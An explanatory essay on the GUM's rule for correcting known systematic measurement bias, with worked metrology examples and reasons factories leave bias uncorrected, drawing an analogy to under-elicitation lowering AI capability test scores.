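# Correcting known systematic effects in measurement: the GUM's rule, the reasons for leaving bias uncorrected, and AI capability scores

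## Bias, correction and uncertainty: the ideas needed

A measurement has a bias when something shifts its results the same way every time. The standard practice in metrology, the science of measurement, is to estimate a known bias, correct the result for it, and state the remaining uncertainty. Laboratories, factories and regulators often skip the correction, sometimes for defensible reasons. People who test AI systems now face the same choice, because they often have reason to think their scores are too low.

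### A machine that reads short

Phillips, Eberhardt and Parry (1997), in *Guidelines for Expressing the Uncertainty of Measurement Results Containing Uncorrected Bias*, work through an example, with invented numbers, of a factory machine that inspects parts 100 mm long. To check the machine, an operator takes 15 measurements of a reference standard, a piece whose length is already known from calibration. The readings have a standard deviation of 3.0 µm (thousandths of a millimetre), and their average is 4.0 µm below the calibrated length.

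The terms for describing this come mostly from the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM), which the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) publishes as *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008). The *measurand* is the particular quantity that someone sets out to measure, which here is the length of the part. Metal expands as it warms, and in another of their examples Phillips and colleagues give a part an expansion of 22 µm per metre per degree, or 2.2 µm per degree over 100 mm. At this level of accuracy, "the length of the part" has no single value until someone specifies a temperature, by convention 20 °C. An inspector who needed the length only to the nearest millimetre could leave the temperature out.

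*Error* is the result minus the true value of the measurand. Suppose the reference standard is exactly 100 mm long and one reading is 99.993 mm. The error is −7 µm. If the average of endlessly repeated readings from the machine would be 4 µm below the true length, the systematic error is −4 µm. The remaining −3 µm is random error, the difference between this reading and that average. The next reading might be 99.998 mm, with an error of −2 µm, made up of the same −4 µm systematic error and a random error of +2 µm.

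The two parts of the error come from two kinds of effect. *Random effects*, such as small differences in how the part sits on the machine, change from reading to reading and average out over many readings. *Systematic effects*, such as a worn probe, shift every reading in the same direction. Bias is the size and sign of the total shift from systematic effects. The operator estimates this machine's bias at −4.0 µm, which is negative because the readings are too low.

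Taking more readings deals with the random part only. If the readings are independent, the standard deviation of their average is the standard deviation of a single reading divided by the square root of the number of readings. With the machine's 3.0 µm, and taking the bias to be exactly −4.0 µm, that gives:

| Readings averaged | Standard deviation of the average | Bias of the average |
|---|---|---|
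| 1 | 3.0 µm | −4.0 µm |
| 15 | 0.77 µm | −4.0 µm |
| 100 | 0.30 µm | −4.0 µm |
| 900 | 0.10 µm | −4.0 µm |

After 900 readings, the operator has a highly repeatable answer that is wrong by forty times its own standard deviation. The error could not be detected from the readings alone, and was revealed only by measuring a piece of known length.

### The correction is an estimate too

The operator can compensate for the bias by adding 4.0 µm to each reading. This added amount is the *correction*, and it equals minus the estimated bias. The operator does not know the bias exactly, because the average of the 15 readings is uncertain by about 0.77 µm and the calibrated length of the reference standard is uncertain by 1.5 µm.

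Both figures are *standard uncertainties*. JCGM defines the uncertainty of a result as a measure of the spread of values that one could reasonably attribute to the measurand, and a standard uncertainty is that spread expressed as a standard deviation. It differs from error. A result may happen to be almost exactly right and still have a large uncertainty, since nobody is in a position to know that it is right. (Metrologists are still arguing over the wording. One JCGM working group wants to define uncertainty as the doubt about the measurand that remains after measuring. According to the minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), the group that maintains the official vocabulary has kept the older, mathematical definition in its current draft.)

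Independent standard uncertainties combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. For the correction this gives √(0.77² + 1.5²), or about 1.7 µm, so the operator should add 4.0 µm with a standard uncertainty of 1.7 µm. Doubling that uncertainty puts the bias between about −0.6 and −7.4 µm, which is good evidence that the machine reads short, though the size of the error remains poorly known. More readings of the same reference standard would hardly help. Nine hundred readings would cut the 0.77 µm to 0.10 µm but leave the total at about 1.5 µm, because the uncertainty about the standard's length is a systematic effect in every reading and only a better standard would reduce it.

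Phillips and colleagues put all the other sources of doubt in a measurement, including the scatter of a single reading, at 5.0 µm. The *combined standard uncertainty* of a corrected result is then

√(5.0² + 3.0²/15 + 1.5²) ≈ 5.3 µm.

In this example, correcting removes an estimated shift of 4.0 µm, while the uncertainty of the correction raises the total uncertainty by only 0.3 µm, from 5.0 to 5.3 µm. The increase would be larger if the correction were less certain.

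An interval of one standard uncertainty either side of the result misses the true value about a third of the time if the possible values follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. For most practical purposes people want an interval more likely to contain the true value, so they multiply the standard uncertainty by a *coverage factor*, *k*, usually between 2 and 3, to get the *expanded uncertainty*. With *k* = 2 the expanded uncertainty here is 10.6 µm, and under a normal distribution the interval contains the true value with a probability of about 95%. A part that reads 99.9980 mm has a corrected length of 100.0020 mm, so the inspector can state that its true length probably lies between 99.9914 and 100.0126 mm. The inspector also has to report the coverage factor, because "± 10.6 µm" alone could mean a standard uncertainty of 5.3 µm doubled or one of 3.5 µm tripled, and anyone using the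 result in a further calculation needs to know which.

### Where the GUM comes from

In 1977 the International Committee for Weights and Measures, the highest authority in metrology, recognised that countries had no agreed way of expressing uncertainty and asked the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) to look into the problem. According to the foreword to JCGM's 2008 text, the BIPM sent a questionnaire to 32 national laboratories and 21 replied. Almost all wanted a common procedure, but they did not agree on what it should be. A working group of experts from 11 laboratories then produced a one-page recommendation, INC-1 (1980), which is the basis for the GUM.

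INC-1 sorts the components of uncertainty by how they are evaluated. A *Type A* evaluation uses the statistics of repeated readings, as with the 0.77 µm above. A *Type B* evaluation uses any other information, such as a calibration certificate, from which the operator might take the 1.5 µm. Both results are treated as standard deviations and combined by the same arithmetic, so the uncertainty of a correction can be combined with ordinary scatter.

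Seven international organisations expanded the recommendation into the full guide, published in 1993. The JCGM, created in 1997, took over the guide and now has eight member bodies, including the BIPM and the International Organization for Standardization. Since 2017 the committee has used the name GUM for a suite of documents, according to the suite's introduction, JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023). The original guide, numbered JCGM 100:2008, is still in force as the part that deals with corrections. BIPM's *JCGM Publications* page lists a 2026 amendment to it, which Bich and Pennecchi (2025), in *Amending an inconsistency in JCGM 100:2008 (GUM 1995 with minor corrections)*, describe as the first in thirty years. The guide assumes throughout that whoever states a result has corrected it for every significant systematic effect they recognise.

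### Capability tests and elicitation

In an AI capability test, a model attempts a set of tasks, such as small hacking puzzles, software repairs or mathematics problems. Its *score* is commonly the percentage it solves. Developers and regulators set *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards or work on it has to stop, and they use some test scores to judge whether a model has reached one.

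A model's score depends heavily on how testers set the model up. *Elicitation* covers the prompts, tools, software, computing budget and extra training that testers use to bring out what a model can do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lists common techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025). Testers can prompt the model to break a task into steps, give it a command line and internet access, or generate several answers and keep the best. They can also place the model in a scaffold, a program that guides it through repeated rounds of acting and revising, or have several copies criticise one another's work.

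Weak elicitation makes a score too low. For example, a model without a command line cannot run a program it has written to see whether it works. A model that exhausts its budget halfway through a task fails it, and is scored the same as a model that had no idea where to begin. Testers usually set the budget in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. In *More compute, more capability* (2026), AISI points out that a fixed budget runs out first on the longest tasks, which tend to be the hard ones that matter most for judging risk.

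Under-elicitation, meaning elicitation weaker than the question calls for, lowers an AI score even when the faults behind it are haphazard. *Motivation for AMENDMENT 1 to JCGM 100:2008 (GUM:1995 with minor corrections)* (Bich, 2025) discusses a similar case in metrology, in which the height of a column of liquid is measured with a gauge that may lean slightly off the vertical. The gauge can lean either way, and its average lean may be zero, but every lean makes the reading too long. Other influences can raise an AI score, such as the presence of test questions in the model's training data. The *shortfall* is the amount by which under-elicitation alone lowers the score.

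AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) gives an illustration in which a model solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens but might solve 30% with 50 million. If a developer had set its safety threshold at 20%, the model would look safe when tested with the smaller budget, and repeating the test would only strengthen that impression. A hundred independent attempts would give the 5% a standard uncertainty of about 2 percentage points, and ten thousand would reduce that to 0.2. As in the table of machine readings, repetition would not reduce the bias, and the score would still be 25 points below the 30% possible with 50 million tokens.

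Whether 5% is wrong, though, depends on the measurand. It may be accurate as the success rate with 2 million tokens, but it is much too low as an estimate of what a well-funded attacker could get out of the model. A capability score therefore needs a description of the elicitation, just as the measurement of the metal part needs a stated temperature. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers report AI capabilities, points out that a claim about a model's capability that doesn't describe the elicitation is really a claim about a testing configuration.

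Developers do not always settle this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's promise to use prompt engineering, fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and tools to avoid underestimating its models when it checks them against a threshold. The reviewers gave the company 50% on this criterion and complained, among other things, that it had not tied its elicitation to the efforts that people trying to misuse the model would make.

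The machine's operator could measure a piece of known length, but AI testers have no model of known capability to test. They can strengthen the elicitation and watch the score. If it is still rising when the budget runs out, AISI treats the reported figure as a lower bound. The tester then knows the direction of the bias but not its size, whereas the operator had an estimate of both. Metrologists have only begun to take up such problems. The JCGM working group in charge of the GUM held a workshop on AI in November 2025. According to the committee's minutes, one of the workshop's conclusions was that metrology and AI need a shared terminology.

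In one series of hacking tests, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that results stay comparable over time, and it acknowledges that the results understate what the best models can do. A factory that knows its machine reads 4.0 µm short may also leave the readings uncorrected, because correcting each one by hand takes time and can introduce mistakes. Neither is hiding anything, but both depart from the GUM's ordinary practice of correcting known systematic effects. These cases raise the question of when someone who knows that a number is biased may report it unchanged.

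## The GUM's position: correct every recognized significant effect

The GUM leaves very little room for reporting a known bias unchanged. Its position rests on three short passages in the 2008 text.

Clause 3.2.3 of the GUM says that nobody can eliminate a systematic error, but it can often be reduced. If the error comes from a recognized effect, the person making the measurement can quantify the effect. If the effect is significant at the required accuracy, they can add a correction, or multiply by a correction factor when the effect is proportional to the quantity. The GUM then assumes that the expected value of the remaining error is zero.

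An "expected" error of zero after correction means only that, given what the operator knows, the possible leftover errors are assumed to balance out around zero. The factory machine that reads 4.0 µm short will still be slightly wrong after the operator adds 4.0 µm, because that figure was an estimate, and it will be wrong by the same amount every time. Assigning probabilities to this fixed error treats probability as a degree of belief. JCGM acknowledges that some traditional treatments reserve probability for repeatable events and so do not assign one to a fixed, unknown offset. For this machine the disagreement matters little. If the 5.0 µm of other uncertainty is scatter and the correction is wrong by one standard uncertainty, 1.7 µm, the interval of ±10.6 µm still contains the true length about 95% of the time. If the correction is wrong by twice as much, the figure is 92%.

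In clause 3.2.4, which contains the rule, JCGM assumes that whoever reports a result has corrected it for "all recognized significant systematic effects" and has made every effort to find such effects. The example is a voltmeter connected across a resistor of high impedance (in the simplest case, high resistance). The voltmeter draws a little current, which lowers the voltage being measured. The clause gives no figures, but suppose a fixed current produces exactly 1 V across a 1 MΩ resistor, and the meter's own resistance is 10 MΩ. With the meter connected, some of the current bypasses the resistor and the reading drops to 10/11 of a volt, or 0.909 V. Multiplying by 1.1, which is one plus the ratio of the two resistances, restores the 1 V. Both resistances have to be measured, however, and if their ratio is uncertain by 2%, the correction removes a shift of 0.091 V but adds a standard uncertainty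 of about 0.002 V, which the user combines with the other components of uncertainty.

The third passage, a note to clause 6.3.1, is about leaving out a known correction and enlarging the stated uncertainty to compensate. JCGM advises against this except in "very special circumstances", and works out one such case, in which correcting every point on a calibration curve would cost too much. It also warns against confusing the evaluation of uncertainty with setting a safety limit.

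The GUM's rule on corrections is not a legal duty. Clause 3.2.4 is an assumption about the state a result should be in before the guide's arithmetic applies to it, and elsewhere JCGM uses the word "recommends" for corrections. The International Organization of Legal Metrology, which republishes these texts for its member states, classes the GUM as a Guide. In the foreword to its edition of JCGM's 2020 guide on measurement models, it describes its Guides as informative, unlike its Recommendations, which members must implement as far as they can. A laboratory may still be bound indirectly, because standards organisations have adopted the GUM's principles in many of their own documents, as JCGM notes in the 2023 introduction.

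### "Recognized", "significant" and "suspected"

An effect is recognized once someone has identified it. It is significant if it is large enough to matter, and the 2008 text gives two ways to judge this. In clause 3.2.3, JCGM compares the effect with the accuracy that the measurement requires. In clause 3.4.4, it allows people to ignore a correction that is insignificant compared with the combined standard uncertainty. The two tests can give different results. An inspector who needs a part's length only to the nearest millimetre can ignore a 4.0 µm effect, even if it is three quarters of the machine's combined standard uncertainty. Neither clause gives a numerical cut-off.

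In the introduction to the 2008 text, JCGM uses broader wording and describes evaluating all the "known or suspected" components of error, then applying "the appropriate corrections". A suspected error should therefore be evaluated, and the appropriate correction depends on the result.

Annex E shows how this works for an offset that nobody can observe. A procedure requires the laboratory to calculate an input from a power series, a formula with infinitely many terms, of which the laboratory knows only the first few exactly. The inexact terms shift every result by the same unknown amount, so repeating the measurement won't reveal the shift. JCGM advises describing the possible offset by a probability distribution, however simple, based on the knowledge that led the laboratory to suspect it. If that knowledge doesn't indicate the offset's direction, the distribution is centred on zero, which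 leaves the result unchanged but increases its uncertainty.

In its 2020 guide, JCGM calls a systematic effect "poorly understood" when little is known about its size or even its sign. It gives a worked example on cadmium leaching out of ceramic tableware, where the amount released depends on the acid's strength, the duration of the test and the temperature. The model has a correction factor for each. All three factors equal exactly 1, so they do not change the result, but they add relative standard uncertainties of 0.08%, 0.1% and 6% respectively. Temperature alone accounts for a large part of the final combined relative standard uncertainty of 9.7%. An effect that is poorly understood in one laboratory may be well understood in another that has studied it more closely, and the second laboratory should correct for it.

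### The reported value should be the best estimate

The GUM's definition of uncertainty comes with a note that the result of a measurement is the best estimate of the measurand. In an earlier introduction to the GUM, from 2009, JCGM explains "best" as having the smallest expected squared difference from the quantity. Suppose that, on everything the operator knows, the possible values of the measurand have mean *m* and standard deviation *u*. If the operator reports some number *a*, the expected squared difference is

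*u*² + (*m* − *a*)².

The first term is the same whatever the operator reports. The second is zero only when *a* equals *m*, and an operator who knowingly leaves a bias in has chosen an *a* different from *m*. For the factory machine, *u* is 5.3 µm and the raw reading puts *a* 4.0 µm away from *m*, so the typical error (the square root of the expression) is 6.6 µm for the raw reading and 5.3 µm for the corrected one.

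The choice to square the difference treats errors upward and downward as equally bad. If an oversize part jams the assembly and an undersize one only rattles, a buyer may prefer a figure that leans high. But the buyer still needs the corrected figure to judge how far above it to go, so any adjustment for unequal consequences should come after the correction rather than replace it. A more serious weakness is that the argument needs *m* to be roughly right, and a sufficiently unreliable correction can add more error than it removes.

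### A fixed bias breaks the interval

Call the true value *Y* and suppose the reported result is *y* = *Y* + *b* + *e*, where *b* is a fixed bias and *e* is a random error from a normal distribution with standard deviation *u*. The laboratory states the interval *y* ± *ku*. That interval contains *Y* whenever *b* + *e* lies between −*ku* and +*ku*. Dividing by *u*, and writing δ for *b*/*u*, the condition is that *e*/*u* lies between −*k* − δ and *k* − δ. The probability of this is

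Φ(*k* − δ) − Φ(−*k* − δ),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. With no bias and *k* = 2 this gives the familiar 95%. With a bias of one standard uncertainty it is Φ(1) − Φ(−3) = 0.8413 − 0.0013, or 84%. With a bias of two it is Φ(0) − Φ(−4), or 50%. The table takes the bias to be negative, as with the machine.

| Size of the bias, in standard uncertainties | Interval contains the true value | True value lies above the interval | True value lies below it |
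|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.4% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 0.25 | 94.8% | 4.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 92.7% | 6.7% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 84.0% | 15.9% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 50.0% | under 0.1% |
| 3 | 15.9% | 84.1% | under 0.1% |

The upper rows help show what "significant" means. A bias of a quarter of a standard uncertainty lowers coverage by less than one percentage point, which hardly anybody would notice. A bias of one standard uncertainty more than triples the rate of misses and puts nearly all of them on one side. Describing the interval only as "a bit less reliable than stated" would hide that one-sidedness.

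If a bias is left uncorrected, reducing the other uncertainty makes the reported interval less likely to contain the true value. The uncorrected machine has a bias of 4.0 µm and other uncertainty of 5.0 µm, so an interval of ±10.0 µm (twice the other uncertainty) contains the true length about 88% of the time. If the factory buys better fixtures and cuts the 5.0 µm to 2.0 µm, the interval shrinks to ±4.0 µm. The bias now equals two standard uncertainties, and the coverage falls to 50%.

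The laboratory can restore the coverage by widening the interval, but the note to 6.3.1 discourages this. With a bias of two standard uncertainties, the laboratory would need a coverage factor of about 3.7 instead of 2. The interval would be almost twice as wide, and much of the extra width would lie on the side where the true value almost never is. Applying the correction would move the interval to the right place and widen it only slightly, to account for the correction's own uncertainty.

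### Other people reuse the result

A measured value often becomes an input to somebody else's measurement. JCGM therefore wants a statement of uncertainty to be transferable, so that the next person can put it straight into a further calculation. The formula for doing this comes from writing each input as its true value plus an error, squaring the total error and averaging. For a sum of two inputs with errors ε₁ and ε₂, the average is

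E[(ε₁ + ε₂)²] = E[ε₁²] + E[ε₂²] + 2E[ε₁ε₂].

When the errors are independent and each has an average of zero, the last term disappears and the variances add. This step relies on the zero average in clause 3.2.3. If the errors instead have averages *b*₁ and *b*₂, and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the result is σ₁² + σ₂² + (*b*₁ + *b*₂)². The biases add before they are squared, so their contribution grows faster than that of the scatter. With ten inputs that share the same bias *b* and standard deviation σ, the biases contribute 100*b*² and the scatter contributes 10σ².

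Suppose the factory leaves its readings uncorrected and accounts for the bias by enlarging the standard uncertainty from 5.3 µm to 6.6 µm, the typical error worked out above. For a customer who buys one part, doubling 6.6 µm gives an interval that contains the true length about 96% of the time. Another customer lays ten parts end to end and needs the total length. Unaware of the bias, they combine the ten uncertainties as if the errors were independent and get 21 µm, or an expanded uncertainty of ±42 µm. But the ten readings together are about 40 µm short, so this interval contains the true total only a little more than half the time.

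Correcting the readings removes the 40 µm, but all ten corrections share the same error, so their uncertainties can't be combined as if they were independent. In another of JCGM's examples, ten 1,000 Ω resistors are calibrated against a single standard with a standard uncertainty of 0.1 Ω. Their combined uncertainty in series is 1 Ω, but the formula for independent inputs would give only 0.32 Ω. Similarly, the customer with ten parts needs to know that the 1.7 µm uncertainty of the correction is common to all of them, which makes the correct standard uncertainty for the total about 23 µm.

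A fair objection is that the factory could print the bias on the certificate and let the customer add the 40 µm. JCGM advises reporting too much information rather than too little, including every correction and its source, so that someone can update the result later. The argument from reuse is therefore strong when the bias is included only in an enlarged uncertainty, but much weaker when the raw result is published with the estimated bias and that estimate's uncertainty.

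### Realistic uncertainties instead of "safe" ones

Before the GUM, many laboratories thought a stated uncertainty should never be too small, and often made it large on purpose. They also kept "random" and "systematic" uncertainties apart, with a separate rule for combining each, and sometimes chose the rule to make the total safely large. The GUM rejects both practices in Annex E. It treats the uncertainty that remains after a correction as the same in nature as the uncertainty from scatter.

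One reason not to pad an uncertainty is that overstating it also causes harm. An uncertainty that is too small leads people to trust a value too much, sometimes with disastrous results. One that is too large leads them to buy better instruments than they need, throw away good products or turn down a competent calibration laboratory. JCGM concludes that it is "not normally possible" to decide in which direction an error would be safe.

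"Normally" allows exceptions, and they are easy to find. Suppose a laboratory's method finds too little lead in drinking water. A health inspector knows that an overestimate is safer and would prefer one. But a water company deciding which pipes to dig up first and a researcher averaging results from a hundred towns use the same figure, and they want it unbiased. So the claim that nobody can identify a safe direction is right for a figure with many users, but too strong when there is only one user with one concern.

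The better argument is that padding is hard to undo. The inspector can add a margin to a realistic figure, but the researcher cannot remove a margin of unstated size. JCGM allows users to multiply an uncertainty by whatever factor suits them, and allows an institution to do so routinely for a particular class of users, provided they start from a realistic uncertainty and state the factor.

### Effects that can only push one way

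Annex F of the GUM also covers effects whose direction is known but whose size is not. Many people would consider these effects impossible to correct for.

One example is the leaning gauge Bich used to explain the recent amendment. If the column of liquid has height *h* and the gauge leans by a small unknown angle β, the gauge reads *l* = *h*/cos β, which is never less than *h*. So *h* = *l*(1 − δ), where δ now stands for 1 − cos β, which is close to β²/2 because β is small.

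The user doesn't know β, but does know roughly how well people set up such gauges. Suppose the lean follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation σ, in radians. If the gauge can lean only within one vertical plane, the average of δ is σ²/2 and its standard deviation is σ²/√2. If it can lean in any direction, both are σ². For a reading of 1,000 mm and a σ of one degree, this gives:

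| Gauge can lean | Correction | Standard uncertainty of the correction |
|---|---|---|
| in one plane | −0.15 mm | 0.22 mm |
| in any direction | −0.30 mm | 0.30 mm |

JCGM corrects for δ even though its most probable value is zero in both cases, because the best estimate depends on the average of the possible values, which is above zero. The correction is also no larger than its own uncertainty. Nobody has measured the lean of this gauge, so the whole correction comes from a judgement about how far such gauges tend to lean. The annex also covers the reverse case, in which the reading is always too short, using the same formula with the opposite sign.

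The second example is a titration. A chemist adds a reagent to a solution until a signal shows that the reaction is complete, and calculates the concentration from the amount added. The signal comes only after the chemist has added enough, so there is always some excess. Under JCGM's procedure, the chemist assumes a probability distribution for the excess. If every value from zero to a limit *C*₀ is equally likely, the mean is *C*₀/2 and the variance is *C*₀²/12. The chemist subtracts *C*₀/2 and includes a standard uncertainty of *C*₀/√12.

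Suppose the chemist adds the reagent in drops of 0.05 mL and takes one drop as the limit of the excess. The correction is −0.025 mL with a standard uncertainty of 0.014 mL. The shape of the distribution is open to argument, and JCGM offers an alternative, half of a normal distribution starting at zero, in which small excesses are more likely than large ones. Its mean is σ√(2/π), so with σ at 0.025 mL the correction would be −0.020 mL with a standard uncertainty of 0.015 mL. The choice of shape matters little here because the two corrections differ by only 0.005 mL, well below the uncertainty of either.

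Under the even distribution, subtracting half of *C*₀ reduces the mean squared error from *C*₀²/3 to *C*₀²/12. This halves the typical error, even though no one has measured the excess in a single titration. But when the true excess is less than a quarter of *C*₀, the correction leaves the result further from the truth than before. That happens in one titration out of four, and it could happen in nearly all of them if the chemist has badly overestimated *C*₀.

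So a laboratory does not have to measure the size of an effect before correcting for it, but it does need a defensible distribution of the effect's possible values. If those values all lie on one side of zero, the correction cannot be zero. In its 2020 guide, JCGM extends this principle to lopsided random effects, which often bias a result, and suggests calculating the correction from how widely the effect varies.

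An AI tester who suspects under-elicitation could follow the same procedure. The chemist can justify *C*₀ from the size of a drop, and the tester would need a similar basis for estimating how large the shortfall could be.

### Effects that nobody has noticed

JCGM acknowledges that an unrecognized systematic effect cannot be included in the evaluation of uncertainty, although it contributes to the error. A small uncertainty therefore does not guarantee a small error. In Annex D, JCGM describes uncertainty as an estimate of how close the result is to the best value consistent with present knowledge, a weaker claim than closeness to the true value. Users can rely on a result and its uncertainty only if they have good reason to believe that the laboratory has not overlooked a significant systematic effect.

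This gives laboratories an incentive not to look for systematic effects. A laboratory that looks hard will find some, and then has to correct for them and include the uncertainty of the corrections. If it doesn't look, it can state a smaller uncertainty and still claim to have corrected everything it recognized. The phrase about making every effort is meant to prevent this, but a reader of the final report has little means of checking how much effort the laboratory made.

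JCGM's most useful suggestion for exposing unnoticed effects is to measure the same quantity by different methods or in different laboratories. It also warns that the method with the least variable results may be the one whose uncertainty is hardest to evaluate. Other methods, some not yet invented, might give systematically different results that are just as valid, and repeating the first method would not reveal this.

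### Later documents keep the rule

The 2008 text differs from the 1995 printing only in minor corrections, and the one serious attempt to rewrite the whole guide failed. Slides from AIST, Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, describe a full draft that went to the JCGM's member organisations in December 2014. Its main change was to make Type A evaluations Bayesian, so that probabilities would express degrees of belief throughout the guide. The draft drew 905 comments, most of them hostile, and in 2015 the working group decided to circulate no new draft until the GUM's users were convinced that they needed one.

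The 2026 amendment does not concern the rule on corrections either. The working group's BIPM page lists the draft as "Non-linearity in measurement models", and according to JCGM's minutes of January 2026, it fixes an inconsistency in how the guide treats models that a straight line approximates badly. A review in August 2025 confirmed the status of ISO/IEC's *Uncertainty of measurement* (2008), another edition of the same guide.

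If anything, the newer parts of the GUM suite make the rule firmer. In the 2023 introduction, JCGM writes that a measurement model should contain every quantity that contributes to the estimate, "including all corrections". It adds that leaving out important sources of uncertainty can make results incompatible and lead to wrong decisions about whether a product meets its specification.

The 2020 guide goes into the most detail. JCGM says the model should always include the correction for a well-understood effect, but the laboratory can choose how to find its value, depending largely on the uncertainty it is aiming for. For instance, a laboratory that doesn't measure its air temperature may take the difference from the reference temperature to be zero, provided it includes an uncertainty large enough for the fluctuations it knows about. But if the laboratory already has a value for the correction,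 JCGM calls it "scientifically unsound" to leave the correction out and inflate the uncertainty instead.

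## First reason: correcting costs more than it gains

JCGM's objection to leaving out a known correction is strongest where the correction is easy to apply, as it usually is in a calibration laboratory. On a factory floor, applying it can be expensive. Phillips and colleagues, two of them from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and one from Boeing, admit that leaving a known bias in seems paradoxical, but call such situations "rather common".

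### Why factories leave a bias in

Suppose an automated instrument gives readings that shift slowly with temperature. It has no temperature sensor, and the manufacturer has locked the software that records the results. The operator can only correct the readings by hand, working out each correction on paper and writing down a new number. This is slow for thousands of parts, and an operator who subtracts a 4.0 µm correction instead of adding it doubles the error to 8.0 µm.

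*Treatment of uncorrected bias*, a page in NIST's statistics handbook, also gives the expense of modifying existing software as a reason for leaving bias uncorrected. It adds that correction may not be economically sound if the bias doesn't affect the product's commercial value. In its general guidelines on uncertainty, NIST strongly recommends correcting all recognized significant effects, but accepts that limited resources may sometimes make this impractical.

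Phillips and colleagues give the example of a manufacturer whose position indicators all read about 0.5% too high, with a standard deviation of 0.1% between indicators. The customer requires them to be accurate to 1%. If the errors follow a normal distribution, only about three indicators in ten million would read more than 1% too high. The manufacturer could adjust the production process or correct each unit, but either might be expensive, and the customer would receive an indicator that meets the same specification.

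For its point about commercial value, the handbook cites Turgel and Vecchia (1987), in *Precision calibration of phase meters*, who calculate how far off a meter could be at several levels of correction. A phase meter measures, in degrees, how far one alternating signal runs ahead of another. Turgel, Mulrow and Vecchia, in *NBS Phase Angle Calibration Services* (1988), include sample calibration reports for two meters, with an upper limit on the systematic offset at each level:

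| Correction | Meter tested in 1982 | Meter tested in 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.011° | 0.091° |
| One constant added to every reading | 0.010° | 0.070° |
| Full correction, varying with the reading | 0.007° | 0.020° |

According to the calibration report for the 1982 meter, the customer did not need to apply a correction. The full correction would have changed every reading by less than 0.01°, the smallest step recorded. This case only weakly supports leaving a known bias uncorrected, because the statistical tests had not established that the meter was biased.

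The 1987 meter certainly had a bias, but whether to correct it depends on how accurate the customer needs the readings to be. The meter's repeated readings had a standard deviation of 0.022°. Turgel and colleagues add roughly twice that to the offset limit, for an overall bound of about 0.135° without correction and 0.064° with the full correction. A customer who needs readings accurate to within 0.2° can skip the correction, but one who needs 0.1° can't. Turgel and colleagues describe this as the difference between statistical and practical significance.

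Even in the 1980s, applying the correction was a bigger obstacle than calculating it. Their program ran on a desktop computer with 32 kilobytes of memory and printed a table of corrected angles at ten-degree intervals, but someone still had to correct every reading taken afterwards. Cheaper computing therefore weakens the argument that correcting takes too much work mainly where users can change the software that records their results.

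### Shifting the interval instead of the reading

Phillips and colleagues accept an uncorrected reading only if the person reporting it accounts for the bias explicitly. That person must report the estimated bias with its sign, the combined standard uncertainty calculated as if the correction had been made, and an interval shifted to allow for the bias.

If a reading *y* has an estimated bias *b*, the corrected result is *y* − *b*. Its interval is *y* − *b* ± *U*, where *U* is the expanded uncertainty of the corrected result. This interval extends *U* − *b* above the uncorrected reading and *U* + *b* below it.

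For the machine that inspects 100 mm parts, *b* is −4.0 µm and *U* is 10.6 µm, twice the standard uncertainty of 5.3 µm. The interval extends 10.6 + 4.0 = 14.6 µm above the reading and 10.6 − 4.0 = 6.6 µm below it. Correcting the reading would give the same limits, so the interval still has a 95% chance of containing the true length.

The factory can use the shifted interval to set its acceptance limits. Suppose the specification allows 42.4 µm either side of 100 mm, making the permitted range four times as wide as the uncertainty interval, a ratio that Phillips and colleagues call somewhat typical. The inspector accepts a part only if its whole interval lies inside the specification. The limits would be 31.8 µm either side of 100 mm for corrected readings. For uncorrected readings, they become 35.8 µm below and 27.8 µm above, and exactly the same parts pass.

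Phillips and colleagues point out that someone locked out of an instrument's software may still be able to set these acceptance limits. The factory then changes two numbers once instead of correcting every reading. In effect, this applies the correction to the limits, where it takes the least work. This answers much of JCGM's objection when parts are measured only to accept or reject them. It does not help anyone who later treats the recorded length as correct.

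The bias also has to be stated separately because a shifted interval can't be rescaled by multiplying its limits. With a coverage factor of 1, the machine's interval extends 9.3 µm upward and 1.3 µm downward. Doubling those figures gives 18.6 and 2.6 µm, but the correct limits for a factor of 2 are 14.6 and 6.6 µm. A customer who has the bias and the standard uncertainty can calculate the correct interval for any factor, or combine the result with other measurements.

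When there are several biases, their signs matter because opposite biases partly cancel. In another of their examples, a factory's temperature varies between 20 and 30 °C, averaging 25 °C, and the factory does not correct lengths to 20 °C. The part expands by 22 µm per metre per degree and the machine's scale by 9 µm, so a 100 mm part reads too long by 13 × 5 × 0.1 = 6.5 µm on average. If the machine also has a bias of −4.0 µm, the net bias is +2.5 µm. Someone who had recorded only the sizes of the two biases might have added them to get 10.5 µm.

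The temperature example also shows that a shifted interval can be wider than the one a correction would give. The bias changes with the temperature, and its variation around the 6.5 µm average contributes a standard uncertainty of 3.8 µm, which combines with the 7.0 µm from other sources to give 8.0 µm. The interval extends 9.4 µm above the reading and 22.4 µm below, for a width of 31.8 µm. If the factory measured the temperature and corrected each reading, the standard uncertainty would be 7.0 µm and the interval would be 28.0 µm wide, so not measuring the temperature makes the interval about 14% wider.

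If the bias were very large, with the machine reading 15.0 µm short, the strict calculation would put the whole interval from 4.4 to 25.6 µm above the reading. Phillips and colleagues worry that a reading outside its own interval would confuse people, so they extend the interval down to the reading. This widens it from 21.2 to 25.6 µm, and the factory has to reject more parts near one end of the specification.

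### Why they don't treat the bias as ordinary uncertainty

Some factories had been adding the bias to the other uncertainties in quadrature, that is, taking the square root of the sum of their squares. Phillips and colleagues object that the coverage factor then no longer corresponds to the stated probability. If the bias is two standard uncertainties and the coverage factor is 2, adding the bias in quadrature to the standard uncertainty gives an interval that is much too wide, with nearly 100% coverage, while adding it in quadrature to the expanded uncertainty gives less than 80%.

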